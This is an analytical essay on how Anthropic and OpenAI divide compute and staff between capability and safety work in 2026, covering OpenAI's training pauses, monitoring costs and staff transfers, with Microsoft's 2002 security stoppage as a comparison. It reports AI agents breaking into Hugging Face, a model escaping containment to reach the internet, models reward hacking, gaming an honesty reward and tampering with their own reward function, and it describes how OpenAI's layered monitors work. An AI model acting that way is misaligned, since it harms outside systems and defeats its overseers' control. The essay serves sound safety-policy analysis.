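If these figures can be multiplied, safety research would take about 4 percent of all Anthropic's compute (6 percent of 66 percent). That compute would cost $356 million for the half-year (6 percent of $5.93 billion), or about $14 million a week.

These are reasonable guesses, but only at the order of magnitude. The 6 percent figure is from July, while the dollar figures cover January to June, when compute spending was rising quickly. Second-quarter revenue was $11.6 billion, and Anthropic took in $2.08 for each dollar it spent on compute, so compute cost about $5.6 billion in that quarter and $3.4 billion in the one before. At the second-quarter rate, if compute was divided among uses in the same way, the safety work would have cost about $17 million a week. The $5.93 billion also covers internal use, which includes staff running Claude for work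 unrelated to AI research.

The units are a harder problem. Soni describes the 6 percent as a share of computing power, the filing counts dollars, and engineers usually count chip-hours. These measures can give very different shares for the same developer. Suppose a developer has 90 new chips and 10 old ones, and gives the old ones to its safety teams. If each old chip is a third as fast as a new one and half as expensive to rent, safety research has 10 percent of the chip-hours, 5.3 percent of the spending and 3.6 percent of the computing power. All three figures are correct, so the developer could make safety's share look larger by publishing chip-hours.

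Compute spending can also change when no work moves. Anthropic records the cost of long-term capacity when it becomes available, whether or not anyone is using it. It also pays more per unit for the short-term compute it buys when demand exceeds supply.

Comparing developers is even harder, because they account differently for sales through cloud partners. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models on their own clouds. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that Anthropic counts all the revenue from these sales and pays for the compute, whereas OpenAI, before 2026, counted only 20 percent of the revenue and did not pay for the compute. If a developer uses 70 units of compute for research and 30 for customers, with 10 of the 30 on a partner's cloud, research takes 70 percent of the compute by Anthropic's method but 78 percent (70 of 90) by OpenAI's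 old method, which leaves out the partner's 10 units.

The developer may also lack operational control over the chips on a partner's cloud, as Epoch AI notes, and so be unable to reassign them to research. Anthropic may therefore be unable to move some of the compute behind its $2.38 billion to safety work.

### Moving up from 6 percent

Safety and capability research draw on the same pool of compute, so the calculation should start from safety's share of research compute. If that share rises from s to t and the pool stays the same size, other research loses a fraction (t − s) / (1 − s) of its compute. Raising the share from 6 to 20 percent takes 14 of the other 94 percentage points, so other research loses about 15 percent of its compute. Raising it to 50 percent takes 44 of the 94 points, or about 47 percent.

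A developer can reach the same shares without cutting anything by giving new chips only to safety research. The last column shows how much the pool would have to grow.

| Target safety share of research compute | Cut to other research, if the pool is fixed | Growth of the pool, if nothing is cut |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 4 percent | 4 percent |
| 20 percent | 15 percent | 17.5 percent |
| One third | 29 percent | 41 percent |
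| 50 percent | 47 percent | 88 percent |

Giving safety all the growth in research compute could raise its share quickly. Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use rose about fivefold in a year. If its research compute keeps growing at that rate, this approach would bring the safety share to 20 percent in about five weeks and 50 percent in a little under five months. Capability teams would keep the compute they have but get no more during that time, while rivals presumably kept growing. For a frontier developer, that is a real slowdown. Safety teams might also struggle to find good uses for so much compute so fast, since at 50 percent they would have more than fifteen times what they had in July.

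Stopping final training runs would not free enough compute to meet the higher targets. If Anthropic's final runs took 9.6 percent of its research compute, as Denain and Wu estimated for OpenAI, and it gave all of that to safety, the safety share would rise from 6 to 15.6 percent, still short of 20 percent. With the 22.6 percent they estimated for MiniMax, it would reach 28.6 percent. These sums mix one company's spending with another's computing power, so the results are only rough. Even so, a developer that wants safety research to have half of its research compute would almost certainly have to cut experiments too.

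How much a safety target takes from other work also depends on whether it is a share of research compute or of all compute. Raising safety research to 20 percent of research compute would take 15 percent of the compute used for other research. On the rough multiplication above, safety research starts at about 4 percent of all compute, while capability research and internal use have about 62 percent. Reaching 20 percent of all compute would therefore take 16 percentage points from those two uses, a cut of about 26 percent, assuming customers lose nothing. Counting more of the mixed work as safety would make the required cut smaller. If the true starting share were 11 percent of research compute, reaching 20 percent would take only 10 percent of the compute used for other research.

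### Whether compute measures safety effort

Infobae reports that Anthropic qualified its own figure by noting that safety research usually needs less compute than training very large frontier models. Someone studying the inside of a finished model may use a few chips for a week and then spend a month thinking about the results. On this view, a company could have excellent safety research at 6 percent, and raising the number would only improve appearances.

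Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, by Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, so its compute bill for the half-year comes to about $1.7 million per employee. At that ratio, a compute share mostly reflects where the biggest training jobs are. A company could hire a hundred more alignment researchers, a large increase for any safety group, and barely change the share of its compute that goes to safety.

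The objection works better as a criticism of the measure than as a defense of the present split. The Superalignment team's experience at OpenAI suggests that at least some alignment research needs more chips than it gets. Automated researchers should increase that need, because their labor consumes compute. The 6 percent figure can't show whether Anthropic does enough safety research, but it can be used to calculate how many chips would have to move to give safety research a different share.

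Westover and Sheffield treat activities that use little compute as negligible, and say it hardly matters how a definition classifies them. That is sensible for limiting capability research, since a small job can't use up much of the limit. But ignoring these activities when measuring safety research leaves out some work worth counting.

Anthropic replies that the share shows where a company concentrates its resources and how its priorities change over time. Even a biased measure can track those changes if the bias stays the same. Anthropic has published only one data point so far, though it has said it will keep publishing. Readers would also need the totals to interpret a series of shares. If research compute grows fivefold in a year and the safety share falls from 6 to 4 percent, safety research still gets more than three times as much compute as before. An observer who saw only the percentages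 would conclude that the company was cutting back on safety research. During a pause, the percentages would instead overstate the growth in safety research, as with the finished training run that raised the share to 8.6 percent. Publishing chip-hours as well as percentages, averaged over a quarter rather than a week, would remove most of the ambiguity.

### What OpenAI publishes, and what an audit could check

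OpenAI has published a different measure, perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the internal measurements and argued that developers should use perplexity to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed the release but pointed out that it covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, and so misses at least half of the picture. Perplexity has the advantage over a compute share of reflecting progress from better methods as well as from more chips. But because it measures how strong the models have become, nobody can use it to work out what OpenAI gives to safety research.

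A fuller disclosure would show how all compute is divided. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example with invented figures: 64 percent for capability research, 4 percent for other research, 19 percent for serving customers, 4 percent for the classifiers that screen for misuse, and 7 percent idle. The "other" category, which includes safety research, would be about 6 percent of research compute, so the example may be based on Anthropic's figure. The idle figure is the most useful addition because, in a pause, it would show whether the freed chips were being used.

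Outsiders currently have to take Anthropic's labels on trust. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organizations access to its internal systems and data, and to have them monitor measurements like this one. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) says an auditor has to check both that the compute it can see is doing what the company claims and that there is no other compute it can't see. An evaluator inside Anthropic could probably check the labels, but finding hidden compute would take an inventory of chips across all of Anthropic's suppliers.

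Dean and Larsen (2026), in the full version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log the chip-hours of every workload and weight them by chip type, which would deal with the old-hardware problem. They think a robust audit could keep the error to about 6 percent even if a company tried to cheat. That is accurate enough to tell whether capability research uses 64 percent of a fleet or 20 percent. But if the 6 percent is a fraction of the whole fleet, it is larger than the share of compute Anthropic appears to use for safety research.

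## OpenAI's 2026 training pauses: what was freed and where it went

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of the agents' hacking skills. A few weeks later, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level in its Preparedness Framework. A model at that level can attack well-protected systems without human help.

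OpenAI paused parts of its frontier training that summer and much more of it in September. The two pauses are probably the best real test so far of what happens to compute when capability research slows. OpenAI measured where some of the chips went, and most of those moved to training and experiments on other models. Nobody has published how much compute moved to alignment research.

### What stopped and for how long

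The first pause began on July 20, when OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI shut down the service that runs code during training. It also paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It restored a limited version of code execution fairly quickly and then decided, one workload at a time, what could resume.

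| What stopped | When | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for deployment | Two weeks, after the July incident | Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls |
| Astra work that did not meet new security requirements | From August 7 | Resumed piece by piece, with many workloads still stopped on August 18 |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 | Restarted under new safety and security requirements |
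| Some smaller experimental training runs | Still stopped on September 1 | No end date given at the time |
| Training, evaluation and tool-using inference of the most capable models | September 20 to October 1 | Resumed without internet access |

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the August 7 restrictions, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports the restart of the largest run. The pause in that run lasted at most 39 days, counting from the July 20 shutdown. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued in the meantime, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

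The September pause was shorter and much broader. OpenAI halted work on its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed on October 1 after 11 days, which puts the start on September 20. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to September 2, which looks like a misprint.

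Before restarting training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws, which the company fixed. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI gave its account of the restart on October 23, three weeks after it happened.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced a third pause by late November. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated November 18, says that OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage of development. It also describes holding back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, as part of the same policy of pacing the company's work.

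### Where the Astra chips went

The only measurements of reallocation are in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which tracks the GPUs (AI chips) that OpenAI assigned to a set of reinforcement learning workloads. It leaves out the rest of the company's compute, so it can't show whether chips moved elsewhere, such as to interpretability research or to serving customers.

Between July 20 and August 6, compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. OpenAI used most of the chips still running Astra-class experiments to test safety and security improvements. This is the best evidence that protective work replaced capability research, but those chips were most of a much smaller total, and the tests covered security as well as safety. Checking that a training run works inside a sealed environment teaches researchers very little about alignment. OpenAI does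 not say what happened to the chips freed from reinforcement learning in those weeks, and some probably sat idle.

The next week, after the new restrictions of August 7, the allocation to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 percent, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent. The increase offset about 85 percent of the decline.

These three numbers are enough to work out the shares. If A is Astra's allocation before the restrictions and B is everyone else's, then 0.85 × 0.592A = 0.172B, so B is about 2.9 times A.

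| Reinforcement learning chips | Before August 7 | The week after |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 |

Astra lost about 15 units. Other models gained about 13, and roughly 2 left these workloads altogether.

The 13 units may include some alignment research, since alignment teams train models too, but OpenAI did not break down the chips by purpose. It says the pattern is consistent with researchers switching some training and experiments to models other than Astra, and that this matches anecdotal reports from staff. If safety research got 6 percent of the 13 units, the share that Anthropic reports for its own research compute, it gained 0.8 of a unit. This estimate is crude because it uses another company's ratio, but giving safety research much more would have required a decision by someone at OpenAI, and the company has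 not described one about these chips.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* concludes that the compute was moved to other work and stayed in use. That is right for the week in question, but the restriction covered only one class of model, so researchers could run their experiments on another. A cap on all capability research would have prevented that, and more of the chips would have had to go to safety research, serve customers or sit idle.

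OpenAI concludes that compute "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses" when new controls arrive. Nobody seems to have reserved the chips for anything else.

Other figures from the same period also suggest that research stayed busy. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. By the middle of that month, AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays of labor for every human workday in the research organization. But OpenAI's compute had also grown, so the number of experiments per experimenter might have been even higher without the pause.

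Heath reported in TIME that resources moved toward safety. That may well be true of people and management attention, and engineers did move to security work. As for compute, OpenAI has published the monitoring overhead and the Astra figures above, but neither measures how much compute moved to alignment research.

### What OpenAI did with the time

OpenAI organized its response to the Hugging Face incident under four headings: security and containment, monitoring, alignment, and incident response. Much of the effort went into security and containment, particularly in the research environments. OpenAI separated risky workloads from the internet and from one another, removed shared services that an agent might exploit, and began testing the boundaries continuously. It says this took substantial engineering work and brought "great cost and delays to frontier research," but gives no figure in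 dollars or chip-hours. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes part of the testing as "high-compute red-teaming," in which the company's strongest models attack its own defenses.

OpenAI also applied alignment techniques at more stages of reinforcement learning, improved the models that score behavior so they would catch more unsafe actions, and trained its models to be more honest about what they had done. All of this uses compute inside a capability run, so it would be hard to classify as either capability or safety work. OpenAI was also mainly applying methods it already had. The work might lead to a new method, but the company was trying to make specific models fit to continue.

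Astra's results look good. In one evaluation, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to cheat this way in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI also replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in simulation, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol.

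OpenAI attributes this improvement to several long-running alignment projects, some of which changed the data used in the first stage of training long before the Hugging Face break-in. The pause should not get the credit, though it may have helped slightly by giving the teams a few more weeks and a stricter standard to meet.

### What monitoring costs

Monitoring is the only protective measure for which OpenAI has published how much compute it uses. Detectors that need little compute first check a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. If they find something worrying, they pass the case to more capable AI investigators that use more compute, and serious cases go to staff. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that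 the alert is a false alarm.

OpenAI requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluation. After August 7, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. It estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference being monitored, though this varies a lot between workloads.

If monitoring takes 20 units of compute for every 100 units of inference, the company needs 120 units to get the same work done. If it has only 100, the models can use about 83 (100 divided by 1.2) and the monitors use the other 17. The models then do about a sixth less work than before.

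The monitoring overhead applies only to inference that falls under the rule, so its share of OpenAI's total compute depends on how much inference that is. The developer in the first section's ledger uses 10 of its 100 monthly units for internal agents and 55 for training. If half of the training compute is inference with tools, mostly in reinforcement learning, monitoring covers 37.5 units and requires 7.5, more than the 5 units this developer gives to safety research.

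At any company, a pause also frees compute only once, while monitoring keeps using it after the pause ends. In the invented ledger, stopping that developer's large training runs for two weeks would free about 12 units, which monitoring at 7.5 units a month would use up in about seven weeks.

Monitoring has expanded since August, and by November it covered OpenAI's frontier models in most internal and external settings, including every internal use with tools. Deutscher (2026) suggested in *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs* that the overhead could eventually lead to higher prices. But the first monitored workloads were mostly research, where the overhead comes out of the research budget.

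An automated researcher working on alignment uses tools on a strong model, so it needs the same monitoring as one working on capabilities. It may need even more, because researchers who deliberately provoke bad behavior will presumably set off the detectors often, and each alarm brings in the more expensive investigators.

Monitoring gives researchers records of real misbehavior to study. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) includes a section on what the monitors have found in the company's internal traffic. That material could be useful for alignment research, but researchers still need time and compute to study it.

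### Safety work stopped too

The July restrictions depended on what a workload could do, regardless of its purpose. A test of whether an agent will break its rules has to give the agent tools and a chance to break those rules. To a security engineer, such a test is at least as dangerous as an ordinary training run.

Safety work stopped along with the rest. On August 18 a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move into secured environments, and OpenAI said it was moving safety and alignment workloads first. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports the same order. This was sensible, and it is the clearest preference for safety work that OpenAI has described from that period. But even the safety workloads had to wait for a secured environment. OpenAI has not said how many of them stopped or how long they waited.

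In a planned slowdown, a developer can stop a large training run and let its alignment teams use the chips the next day, with the software and agents they already know. After a containment failure, the developer can't trust the clusters and shared services that all its researchers use. The chips are free, but nobody has approved an environment to use them in, and the engineers who could build one are busy with repairs. Some interpretability work on finished models could probably continue.

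The September pause had a similar problem. It covered evaluation and tool-using inference as well as training, so under its announced terms alignment teams lost their strongest automated researchers for 11 days. Security work evidently got an exception, because the agents that probed OpenAI's defenses before the restart needed tools. OpenAI also used the time for work that needs few chips. On September 28 it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, early guidelines for the structured evidence it thinks developers should have to produce before continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run.

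A developer could avoid much of this by building a secured environment for safety research before it needs one. OpenAI may now have such an environment, since it has moved its frontier training offline. If it paused again because a model seemed misaligned, and the containment had held, its alignment teams could perhaps keep working, though a new escape would probably stop them again.

### A cost borne for safety, or a repair

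OpenAI presented the August pause as a sacrifice it made for safety. Altman told TIME that getting AI safety right mattered more than any company's momentum, and Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's safety and alignment research, said "we are very far from everything running back to normal," as Forkast reported.

OpenAI slowed work on Astra when it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level, more than three weeks before it concluded that it had. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the Preparedness Framework required this. OpenAI was therefore following a rule it had written in 2023, even after doing so had become expensive. Unlike the compute pledge of the same year, the rule specified a condition and an action. OpenAI also went first. Days earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026),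 Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own report.

Most of what OpenAI did before each restart was repair to its research environment. Any company whose agents had just broken into other companies' systems would have to make such repairs, even if it cared only about lawsuits and customers. In September, OpenAI tested its containment, fixed the flaws, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training. It had restarted the largest run on August 28, and it shipped Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after the August 7 restrictions. In the one week with good data, most of the Astra chips went to work on other models, and OpenAI has given no reason to think that this was anything other than capability research.

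The compute figures fit better with the view that the pauses were a security repair, though that view doesn't explain everything. OpenAI said in August that it wanted more evidence of alignment before starting its largest run, which a pure security repair would not have needed. A repair also doesn't easily explain why the company was still holding back GPT-6.1 Astra after the research environments were running again. But delaying a release doesn't by itself free any training chips.

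Pachocki, the chief scientist, published an essay on the same day as the allocation figures, writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. If they do, a developer will probably have to decide in advance who gets the freed chips, judging by the August data. OpenAI delayed some capability research by weeks and lost engineering time and momentum, but it had no arrangement for sending the spare compute to alignment.

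OpenAI could settle much of the remaining uncertainty with records it already keeps. It knows how many chips each class of model used each week, and sorting those workloads by purpose would show whether alignment research grew during the pauses. Outsiders may not see that breakdown soon. On November 16 the company signed agreements with four independent assessors, but Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judges that their access falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Their first assessments will examine alignment and safeguards, not how chips were allocated.

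## Moving people: Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, Microsoft in 2002

OpenAI measured where some of its chips went in August 2026, but it has published much less about where its people went. OpenAI and Anthropic both took engineers off their normal work that year and put most of them on security. Microsoft made a similar but much larger move in early 2002, when it stopped developing Windows for about two months so that its developers could look for security flaws. None of the three companies retrained a large group of researchers for alignment. That kind of retraining would be slower and would depend heavily on how many experienced people could teach.

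### Anthropic's spring transfer and summer pause

In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began directing a company-wide effort to harden the company's defenses. This effort took priority over other work, including research where necessary. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), roughly 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work. Product teams stopped building most new features. Some researchers temporarily left pretraining and reinforcement learning to work on security and on safeguards against misuse, though Anthropic doesn't say how many.

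The 150 engineers would be about 3 percent of the staff Anthropic had at the end of September, and presumably a somewhat larger share in April. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. In that time Anthropic cut the number of accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data, blocked outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default, and made internal services verify one another's identity. A good product engineer can do much of this without learning a new field, which is probably why the company could move so many people at once.

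The transfer did not prevent the incidents that Anthropic disclosed on July 30, in which its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. The models reached those systems through a third party's test environment that had internet access by mistake. Anthropic acknowledges that its spring effort had overlooked evaluations, especially third-party ones.

Anthropic's pause came after these incidents, when most of the 150 engineers had already gone back. Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and shut off higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (sets of tasks, with a scoring method, on which a model trains) for several weeks. During the pause, it built classifiers that detect and block a model's attempts to escape. By the end of August, most reinforcement learning had resumed, though some environments still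 needed human review. Anthropic does not describe moving any capability researchers to alignment during those weeks.

Anthropic had come closer to one in April, when it froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. Its models had been learning to cheat on tasks, which researchers call reward hacking, and staff were creating new environments faster than the company could check them. While the monitoring teams rebuilt the system, the people who had built the environments tested and repaired them. Anthropic flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs.

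This work probably improved alignment. In a later experiment, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that it knew were hackable. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment, attacked simulated infrastructure and tampered with its own reward function. The same model before this training behaved better, as did several of Anthropic's public models. But repairing environments also helps capability research, because a model that cheats on a coding task isn't learning to code. The builders also didn't have to become alignment researchers, because they were checking work they already understood against a specification that other people had written.

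### A quarter of OpenAI's production engineers

Greg Brockman said in September 2026, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, that OpenAI "took 25% of our production engineers and put them to securing ourselves." He did not say how many engineers moved or for how long. Production engineers generally build and run the systems behind a company's products, so the transfer involved much less than a quarter of OpenAI's technical staff and probably few researchers.

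In *The Defender's Window*, Brockman describes OpenAI's security work. AI models check code changes for vulnerabilities, sort security alerts before people see them, and search for routes an attacker could take through the company's systems. Staff also strengthen ordinary controls such as network isolation, but none of this work is alignment research.

The interviewer asked why OpenAI had not done this earlier, since it had been talking about the cyber risk in February. Brockman replied that a few months earlier the models would have been much less capable and the company would have made much less progress. He also said that early in the year some of its best engineers had built a more secure sandbox, an isolated environment for running models. His argument for waiting is somewhat persuasive for security work, where Astra found vulnerabilities and helped to fix them. It would be a poor reason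 to delay training alignment researchers, because a developer that starts training them when a pause begins may not have anyone ready before it ends.

### Microsoft stops work on Windows

In 2001 two worms, Code Red and Nimda, spread between computers through flaws in Microsoft's software. Late that year, a Microsoft team of between one and two thousand people, which was building a component called the .NET Common Language Runtime, stopped everything except security work until it was satisfied with the product. Steve Lipner, the company's director of security assurance, helped organize the same kind of stoppage for Windows.

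Lipner described the schedule to Stevenson in *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner*. His group planned the stoppage in December and spent January preparing training materials and a database for recording a developer's sign-off on each file in Windows. In the last week of January, about four people trained 8,500 staff, filling a room for about 950 people ten times. From February 1 until the end of March, everyone who contributed to Windows worked only on security. They began with threat models, which set out what an attacker might want from a piece of software and how they could get it. Then they reviewed code, attacked their own software and looked for features they could turn off. Many of the repairs came after people had gone back to normal development.

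Accounts of the stoppage's scale differ. Lipner, in *Practical Assurance*, says over 8,000 people took part, while Microsoft (2003) reports more than 11,000 engineers over ten weeks. Thurrott (2002), in *A Look at Windows .NET Server Security*, says it lasted ten to twelve weeks. Some of these counts may include the training week or people outside the Windows division. The stoppage took about 1,400 person-years of work by Lipner's figures and about 2,100 by Microsoft's.

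The financial cost is less clear. Microsoft's *When It Comes to Protection from Vulnerabilities, Process Trumps “Many Eyes”* puts the cost of training over 13,000 Windows employees at more than $200 million, or about $15,000 each. That figure covers more people than the 2002 stoppage did, so it is not the cost of those two months.

In the first 320 days after each product's release, Microsoft issued 40 security bulletins rated critical or important for Windows 2000 Server and 9 for its successor, Windows Server 2003. Microsoft had no severity ratings when Windows 2000 came out, so it rated those bulletins afterwards. The two-month stoppage wasn't the only possible cause of the drop. Microsoft had also disabled or restricted more than 20 services by default, redesigned its web server and added a final security review before release. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*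 (Lipner and Howard, 2005) called the early results encouraging but said it was premature to make conclusive claims.

In Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft's Steve Lipner*, Lipner recalled the process as chaotic, with the organizers "one step ahead of the developers at every turn" and using threat-modeling methods that were "pretty awful." He thought one of the biggest mistakes was trying to teach everyone penetration testing, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, because most developers won't be good at it.

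| Transfer | Who moved | How long | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from April 2026 | About 150 product engineers, plus some researchers | Until early summer for most teams | Security, reliability, privacy and safeguards |
| OpenAI, 2026 | A quarter of production engineers | Brockman gave no duration | Security |
| Microsoft, early 2002 | 8,000 to 11,000 Windows staff | Two to three months | Security training and review |

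### What a capability researcher would have to learn

Capability researchers already have many of the skills used in alignment research. People in both fields train models, run experiments on large clusters, work out why runs failed and design evaluations. Someone who knows how to reward a model for solving a problem is well placed to study how models learn to get the reward without solving the problem.

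Developers do hire people without safety experience for safety work. In *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, an Anthropic employee recruiting for the company's safeguards teams asked for a strong machine learning background and wrote, "No specific safety experience needed." But those jobs are mostly about preventing misuse, and unlike the applicants, reassigned researchers may not have chosen the work.

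Judging results is harder to learn. A better score on a good test usually means a better model in capability research, but in alignment research a model can score better by learning to look well behaved. In a small example from February 2026, a model that Anthropic was training kept piling on disclaimers to game a reward meant to encourage honesty. A newcomer who watched only the reward would have reported progress. Even people whose job was to check training environments got such judgments wrong, and they sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms.

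Newcomers also need to know which ideas others have tried and why they failed. And they have to ask whether a result on today's models would hold for a stronger one that was trying to hide something. In Lipner's experience with penetration testing, most of Microsoft's developers were not suited to thinking like an attacker, even though they knew the software very well. That is a little discouraging, because a lot of alignment research requires similar suspicion.

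### How many newcomers the experienced staff can guide

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has 100 experienced alignment researchers and each can guide three newcomers. If a pause frees 1,000 capability researchers, the developer can absorb only 300 of them into alignment work, and the other 700 need different work or have to wait.

Supervising newcomers also takes time away from research. If each newcomer needs 15 percent of a supervisor's time, three newcomers take 45 percent, and the 100 supervisors do the work of 55. If the newcomers are a tenth as productive as an experienced researcher in their first month, the 300 of them add the equivalent of 30, and total output falls from 100 to 85. Once the newcomers reach half of full productivity, they contribute 150, and the total is 205 even if they still need as much help.

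So a transfer could plausibly double the amount of alignment research over a long slowdown but reduce it during a short one. Anthropic's environment pause lasted several weeks, and OpenAI's pauses lasted from 11 days to a little over a month. A developer that reassigned hundreds of researchers for such a short time would probably send them back just as they became useful.

Supervision capacity can grow. If a third of the 300 newcomers could guide others after a year, the developer would have 200 supervisors, enough for another 600 people. Experienced researchers may have less time to supervise than this assumes, because they also have to check what AI agents produce.

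The few available staff figures suggest that 100 experienced researchers may be a generous starting point. OpenAI's Superalignment team had about 25 members, who could have guided about 75 newcomers at three each. Anthropic was recruiting 32 safety and security specialists in July 2026, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor. They would work on preventing misuse such as weapons development and fraud, so few of them could supervise alignment research. Neither the 25 nor the 32 includes all of a company's safety staff.

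Microsoft avoided this limit almost entirely, with about four trainers for 8,500 people. Lipner told Infosecurity Magazine that its security group first tried to have two or three people review all the code in Windows and report what they found, which he called "a completely naive approach." The group then focused on training and on methods other teams could apply themselves. Lipner and Howard say that its advisors helped product teams solve their own problems, and in *Lessons Learned About Building Secure Software*, Lipner attributes much of the later program's success to this focus on enabling developers.

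Microsoft's effort worked because the trainers could describe common security flaws in a short course, and each developer then searched code that somebody on the team knew. Anthropic's environment freeze was similar, and other parts of alignment work could probably be organized the same way. Capability teams could look for cheating in their own training runs, improve the records that monitors depend on, or rerun a published alignment experiment on a newer model. A small alignment group could write the instructions and check a sample of the results. Nobody can write such instructions in advance for open-ended research, so the limit of three newcomers, or a similar number, applies there.

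### Who chooses the problems

Experienced alignment researchers would have to choose most of the problems at first. If a reassigned team keeps its old manager and picks its own projects, it will pick ones close to what it already does. But if the existing alignment leads made every choice, hundreds of people would follow the preferences of a few, and the leads disagree about what will work. One compromise would be to let newcomers propose projects after they have finished an assigned one, and give the leads a veto.

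Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy, and says that many of them will need large efforts by people in many departments. A developer could organize this work by keeping its specialists in a central team that advises everyone else, as Microsoft did, or by placing them in the other teams.

A dispute at OpenAI in 2026 was partly about this choice. Its Preparedness team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and divided its work by subject among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI reportedly described the change as streamlining ahead of its stock market listing. Constantin (2026) repeated the report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*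 and added that nobody appeared to have lost a job, but that no single team now had a complete view of the risks.

On August 18, an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, which had published Constantin's article, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Next Web added this response to the article and admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

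Both sides agree that different people are responsible for different risks, but they disagree about whether those people still form a team. Neither account shows whether the amount of safety work rose or fell. The change may matter little if Jain has the authority and staff to compare risks across subjects, but Constantin's worry is reasonable if she mainly receives reports from people whose daily work belongs to other groups. In either case, the size of a named safety team would be a poor measure of how many people work on safety.

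### Whether reassigned staff would do the work

Reassigned researchers might continue capability research under another name. This is a serious problem because much of the work serves both capability and safety, as the repaired training environments did. It can also happen without dishonesty. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, researchers seem to have moved their experiments to other models. A developer can reduce the problem by putting newcomers under alignment managers and checking what their compute is used for. Moving individuals into existing alignment teams would be easier to verify than renaming a whole capability team, but it uses up the managers' time faster.

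Researchers might also leave for a rival that has not slowed down. In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, an account of an informal online conversation, a contributor to Anima Labs who writes as antra argues that the reward for defecting from a pause is enormous. Antra also thinks capability research needs fairly little compute, so regulating the large developers would scatter it among groups that are harder to track. Antra offers no data for this, and the claim about compute looks too strong, because experiments also take a lot of compute and someone who joined a small group would lose a great deal of it.

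A well-funded rival is a more realistic destination. If 100 of the illustrative company's 1,000 capability researchers left for one, the rival would gain 100 productive researchers almost immediately, while the developer that paused would wait months for its 300 newcomers to do the work of 150. An industry-wide slowdown would remove much of the attraction of leaving. A company acting alone could help by protecting the pay and promotion prospects of people who move to safety work, but some researchers prefer building stronger models. Developers can also lose safety researchers, several of whom left OpenAI around the time Superalignment ended. A developer that refuses to slow down may lose the people who could supervise a later transfer.

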